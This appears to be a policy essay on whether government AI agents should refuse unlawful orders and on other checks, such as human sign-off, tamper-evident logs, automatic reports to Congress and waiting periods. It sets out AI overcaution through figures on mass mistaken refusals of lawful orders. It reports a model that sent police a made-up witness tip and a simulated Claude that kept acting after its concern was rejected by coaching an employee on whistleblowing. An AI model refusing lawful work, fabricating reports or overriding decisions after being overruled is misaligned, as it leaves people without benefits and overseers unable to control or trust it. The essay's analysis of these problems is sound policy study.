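An AI that refuses its government's orders limits human control. Voters choose leaders to carry out policies, and software that misreads a statute could stop a lawful policy as effectively as an official who dislikes it. Human officials usually make such mistakes one at a time, but thousands of copies of an AI may make the same mistake at once. If Congress raised disability benefits and the agency's AI misread one clause of the new law, no claimant would get the increase until somebody corrected the error. The workshop report gives a deadlier example, in which an autonomous weapon wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target and leaves the soldiers who rely on it exposed.

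Occasional mistakes would also add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency gives its AI a million lawful instructions and 100 unlawful ones each year. The AI refuses 90 percent of the unlawful instructions and 0.5 percent of the lawful ones. It will refuse 5,090 instructions, of which 5,000 were lawful. Staff who find that 98 percent of refusals are mistakes will soon start overriding them without reading them. An agency could reduce the problem by having the AI ask a question before it refuses, but answering the questions would also take staff time.

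O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate much of this. They would not require obedience to every law, and they would let an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal. They consider slower adoption of AI by government perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal, and hope careful drafting can deal with it. They can answer the charge that the AI would be overruling elected leaders in the same way as defenders of human officials, by saying that elected legislators set the limits. The agent would decline the order without taking over the decision, so people could still do the work themselves.

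This reply is convincing when the law is clear. An agent that refuses to choose audits by party leaves the president every power he lawfully had. The reply is weaker when the law is uncertain, because the agent's reading applies until a court or an official corrects it. It also depends on the agency still having people who can do the work. If the agency has laid off its examiners, a mistaken refusal stops the payments altogether, so the agencies that automate most would have the strongest reason to keep some experienced staff.

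Agencies would need a quick way to correct mistaken refusals, but an official could use the same procedure to force through an unlawful order. A compromise based on Germany's rule for civil servants would have the AI agent object, but obey if a senior official confirmed the order in writing, unless the act was plainly a crime. People would stay in control and answer for the decision. But this would not stop an unlawful order that the government's lawyers had declared lawful, so the waterboarding of 2002 would probably still have gone ahead.

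## What else could delay or expose an unlawful order?

An AI agent that declines an order replaces only one of the four ways officials have refused unlawful orders. Officials have also delayed orders until a court could act, disclosed them, and resigned in public. Reformers have suggested several substitutes for the other three, and O'Keefe and colleagues list most of them as open research questions. Nearly all of these substitutes already exist in law in some form, though legislators wrote those laws for human staff. The substitutes differ mainly in how easily a president who wanted to break the law could get around them.

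### Human sign-off

Requiring a named person to approve an AI system's output (human sign-off) makes most sense for coercive acts, such as searching a home, auditing a taxpayer or stopping a benefit. It ensures that at least one person knows about the act and could refuse, tell somebody or resign.

To get a search warrant, American police have long had to swear to the facts before a judge, whom the president cannot dismiss. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets a computer issue a decision by itself only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion. US agencies have a weaker rule. An April 2025 White House budget office memo requires human oversight and other safeguards for "high-impact" AI, but agencies can waive them. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* notes that the memo also postponed the safeguards'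 deadline to 2026, and warns that mass layoffs make oversight harder.

People who sign off on a program's decisions do not always check them. *Robo-Bureaucrats* (Bailey, 2016) describes software that rated veterans' disabilities for the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2014 staff overrode it in fewer than 2 percent of 1.4 million decisions. Accuracy may not fully explain that low rate, because the software could not detect when veterans exaggerated, and it awarded more than human raters had. Agreeing was also easier, since managers pressed staff to accept the software's ratings and every override went to a supervisor. ProPublica reported a similar problem in 2023 at the insurer Cigna, where doctors using a program that compared treatments with diagnoses had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

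Research since 2020 is more mixed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. But Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, and found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

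The hotline staff had other information about each family, which probably helped them notice errors. An agency could give its reviewers the same advantage by having them read the file before they see the AI's answer. In experiments by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), wrong advice from an AI reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement. The agency could also slip test cases with known errors into the queue, much as airport security managers project fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray images.

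None of these studies tested whether a reviewer would notice an unlawful order. No single file would reveal an order to select claimants by voting district, for example, so someone would have to approve the selection rule as well as the individual decisions.

A president can get around a requirement for human sign-off by choosing who signs. Rozenshtein also expects presidents to interpret such requirements narrowly or ignore them. Forethought suggests two ways to make this harder with military AI. Large groups of weapons could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Or many junior officers could each control a few weapons, so that a general would have to persuade all of them to use the whole arsenal. In the disability agency, each regional manager could be required to approve the decisions for that region. The president would then need dozens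 of signatures again, although the managers would be a weaker check if they saw only their own region's files.

### A minimum number of career officials

Meaningful sign-off requires enough staff to review each decision. If an agency makes a million decisions a year and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes 250,000 hours, or about 140 people working 1,800 hours a year. Five reviewers would have about half a minute for each decision. Congress could require a minimum number of career officials in sensitive work such as audits, benefits and prosecutions. This is the only proposal that could preserve all four forms of refusal, because it would keep the officials who can refuse.

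Congress has set such minimums before. For several years it required the Border Patrol to have at least 21,370 agents, but the agency could not hire enough people to reach that number. Another law caps political appointees at 10 percent of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top managers. It also reserves some of those posts for career officials where the public needs to trust their impartiality.

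A hostile executive could meet a staffing minimum while defeating its purpose. The roughly 8,000 officials whom President Trump reclassified in June 2026 still count as career officials, though he can now dismiss them far more easily. An agency could also keep the required staff away from anything sensitive. To prevent both, Congress would have to count only officials who can appeal a dismissal, and give them access to the AI's instructions and its rules for selecting cases. The Supreme Court might object to the appeal requirement if it extends *Trump v. Slaughter* to ordinary staff. James Sherk's complaint about career officials applies here too, since a guaranteed post also protects someone who stalls a lawful policy.

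### Logs that the executive cannot quietly change

A permanent log would record every instruction an AI agent receives, every action it takes and every change to its system prompt. It could show who gave an unlawful order even if no official saw it given, as the surviving prompts did in the humanities grants case.

The Federal Records Act forbids agencies to destroy records without permission, and would probably cover most of these logs. But when records disappear, the main remedy is a lawsuit by the attorney general, a presidential appointee, to recover them. Inspectors general have a legal right to see their agencies' records, but the president can fire them. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because the president could give notice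 and fire them again.

Rozenshtein proposes a separate inspector general for AI, with technical staff and clearance to examine classified systems, but acknowledges that agencies might come to control their inspector. A log would be safer if someone outside the executive branch could tell whether it had changed. Forethought recommends protecting AI models by taking a digital fingerprint of each one and storing it in several places, and the same technique would suit logs. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single word of the file changes the code, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the code alone. An agency could send a fingerprint of each day's log to a court or the Government Accountability Office. If a judge later ordered the agency to produce the log, the judge could use the fingerprint to check that it was the original.

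This would reveal tampering without giving outsiders any medical records or secrets. It would not help if officials gave the order by telephone or ran an unlogged model on another computer. A president could also use the logs to find officials who had asked the AI whether an order was legal, so the law would have to limit who inside the agency could search the logs.

### Automatic reports to Congress

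Courts and inspectors usually look at a log only after someone suspects wrongdoing. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the government's AI could update congressional committees in real time or automatically comply with subpoenas. They also suggest that one AI could audit another and report its findings without revealing sensitive information.

The 2019 complaint about Ukraine shows why an automatic report might be useful. The intelligence agencies' inspector general judged the complaint urgent and credible, and the law gave the director of national intelligence seven days to pass it to Congress. The director held it back, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that he did not have to send it. Congress learned of the complaint only because the inspector general wrote to the committees himself. The director could not have stopped an automatic report.

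Several laws already require reports to Congress, but people have to send them. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, for example, a president who wants to withhold money must tell Congress, and if he doesn't, the head of the Government Accountability Office must. An automated system could notify Congress of specific events, such as a payment stopped without a legal reason, an official overriding an AI's refusal, or a change to the instructions for selecting audits. Reporting specific events would be more reliable than having the AI decide what counts as a scandal, but it would still produce many reports, most of them about lawful acts.

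The president could classify the reports or claim that they interfere with his control of the executive branch. A congressional committee led by the president's allies might also ignore them.

### Should an AI report wrongdoing on its own?

The case for letting AI report wrongdoing is strongest in a heavily automated agency, where an AI agent may be the only one with a complete view of an unlawful order and doesn't risk losing a salary by reporting it. Forethought wants AI systems in high-stakes settings to alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup.

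An AI could report something that never happened. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

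The website marked the tip as spam and did not forward it. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, more than 11 weeks later, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

The incident shows that a model can invent a witness statement and send it to the authorities without its developer noticing for weeks. It does not show how often an AI with real evidence would get the facts wrong, because the model was making up a task, not reporting a crime it thought it had found. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal, which is reasonable for one tip in a spam folder. But if thousands of copies of a model sent false reports, inspectors might stop reading any reports from AIs. An official could cause this deliberately by giving the AI forged evidence.

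Even an accurate report can worry people if the AI sends it against instructions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Claude raised a concern with a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, said that even if the motives were ethical, this was "clearly an example of AI out of control". In its own account of such case studies, Anthropic lists "coaching a human proxy" among the failures that developers should learn to measure.

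Many people would admire an official who did the same. But investigators can question an official under oath and consider her past record, and one official's mistake is not repeated in thousands of offices. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives similar reasons for caution in its example of Claude discovering mid-task that a customer is running a huge financial fraud. Claude may not know about an innocent explanation or an investigation already under way. It often cannot check the facts or consult a colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence.

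Anthropic therefore wants Claude to raise concerns, ask questions or decline to continue instead of taking more drastic action on its own. It prefers that Claude object before starting a task, since stopping halfway can do more harm than finishing or never starting. Anthropic expects to allow more independence as tools for checking facts improve. Since OpenAI sets a similar limit, an agency's AI built on either company's models would be unlikely to contact Congress without authorisation.

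Congress could authorise a narrow channel for the AI to send suspicious instructions and the related records to an inspector general. A person would investigate before anyone made an accusation. A president who controlled the AI's system prompt could try to close the channel, so inspectors would need to test it regularly with fake unlawful orders.

AI could also help people disclose wrongdoing themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest tools that would let officials contact inspectors general or Congress anonymously. If an examiner asks the agency's AI how to report an order, the AI can explain the lawful routes without overriding anyone. This is much less risky than an AI that recruits the examiner, but it works only if the examiner knows about the order.

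### More than one AI supplier

If one company supplied all of a government's AI, a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty in its models could affect every agency. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy from several providers, and that those providers use models from different AI projects. Two contractors whose products run on the same model would share its weaknesses. Federal law already applies this idea to rockets, with a policy of keeping at least two families of launch vehicles available for national security payloads.

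Having several suppliers can make an unlawful order more or less likely to fail, depending on whether one model's approval is enough. Suppose each of two models independently refuses an unlawful order 90 percent of the time. If the agency can use whichever model agrees, the order fails only when both refuse, which happens 81 percent of the time, less often than with a single model. If both models must approve the order, it fails 99 percent of the time, but lawful orders would also be refused about twice as often as with one model.

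The government now chooses its own AI supplier, as the Defense Department did when it switched from Anthropic to OpenAI. To strengthen refusal of unlawful orders, Congress would have to require a second model's approval for the most dangerous acts and let someone outside the agency choose that model. Even then, as Peterson warned, the two models might have the same weaknesses.

### Time for a court to act

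A waiting period is the closest substitute for an official who delays. In the United States, before the IRS can formally charge most taxpayers the extra income tax it says they owe, it must send a notice and usually wait 90 days. A taxpayer who goes to the Tax Court in that time can have a judge decide before the tax is charged. Similarly, people whose disability benefits the government stops on medical grounds can keep receiving them during the first stages of an appeal, but they generally have to ask within about ten days of getting the notice and may have to repay the money if they lose.

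Congress could require automated agencies to delay any action by an AI system that would harm many people at once. For example, the disability agency might have to publish its selection rule and wait two weeks before stopping more than a thousand payments. This would slow lawful policies too, but an elected leader could plan around a known two-week delay more easily than around an official who stalls in secret.

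Emergency exceptions are the main weakness. The IRS can skip the 90 days if it believes waiting would put the tax at risk, and an agency could claim its benefit cuts were just as urgent. Rozenshtein suggests that emergency declarations should lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, though an AI agent could do a lot of damage in 30 days.

A government can also act before anyone has time to enforce the rule, even without AI. On March 15, 2025, the Trump administration published a proclamation invoking the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 and used the act to fly more than 130 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. A judge ordered the planes to turn back, but they did not. In May the Supreme Court held that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to object, was not enough for others facing removal under the same law. The ruling gave those people time to reach a court, but it came too late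 for the men already flown to El Salvador.

### Damages for the victims

A right to sue for money could deter later unlawful orders and force the government to produce its records, though it would not stop the order at issue. Suing federal officials for violating constitutional rights is much harder than suing state officials, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused since the 1980s to extend a 1971 ruling that allowed some suits against federal officials. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should create a federal right to damages when the government uses AI to violate people's rights.

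Tax law again provides a model. If a federal employee wrongly discloses someone's tax return, the victim can claim at least $1,000 from the government without proving any financial loss. Like the 1998 law on audit requests, this one refers to an "officer or employee", so Congress would need to extend it to AI agents. An agent that leaked 100,000 returns could then cost the government at least $100 million.

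A president could not cancel such a right without Congress, but might consider the order worth the cost to taxpayers. Victims would also need to know that the government had harmed them, which depends on notices, logs or somebody who talks.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Form of refusal it could replace | Would it survive a hostile executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off | Declining, disclosing and resigning | Only if the president cannot choose or easily replace the signer |
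| Minimum career staff | All four | Only if the staff keep their protection from dismissal and can see the orders |
| Permanent logs | Disclosing, usually afterwards | Partly, if outsiders can detect changes and a court can demand the logs |
| Automatic reports to Congress | Disclosing | Partly, but a friendly Congress may ignore them |
| AI that reports wrongdoing | Disclosing | Probably not, if the executive writes its instructions |
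| Several AI suppliers | Declining | Not if the executive can use whichever model agrees |
| Waiting periods | Delaying | Often, if courts enforce them and emergency exceptions are narrow |
| Damages claims | None directly; they may deter orders and expose them later | Yes, but the money comes after the harm |

Waiting periods combined with notice to the people affected look like the best place to start, because they rely on courts that the president does not control and don't require advances in AI. A delay without notice would achieve little, since nobody would know to sue. Human sign-off and career staff would protect more kinds of refusal, but a president can more easily weaken them by changing who holds the jobs.

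Most of these proposals need legislation. Rozenshtein doubts that Congress could find the votes to override a veto, and notes that both parties like presidential power when they hold it. Forethought is more hopeful, arguing that leaders who do not know who will control advanced AI have good reason to limit everyone's use of it. Congress could therefore vote on the rules before the next presidential election and have them start after it, so that neither party could be sure when voting whose president they would restrain.
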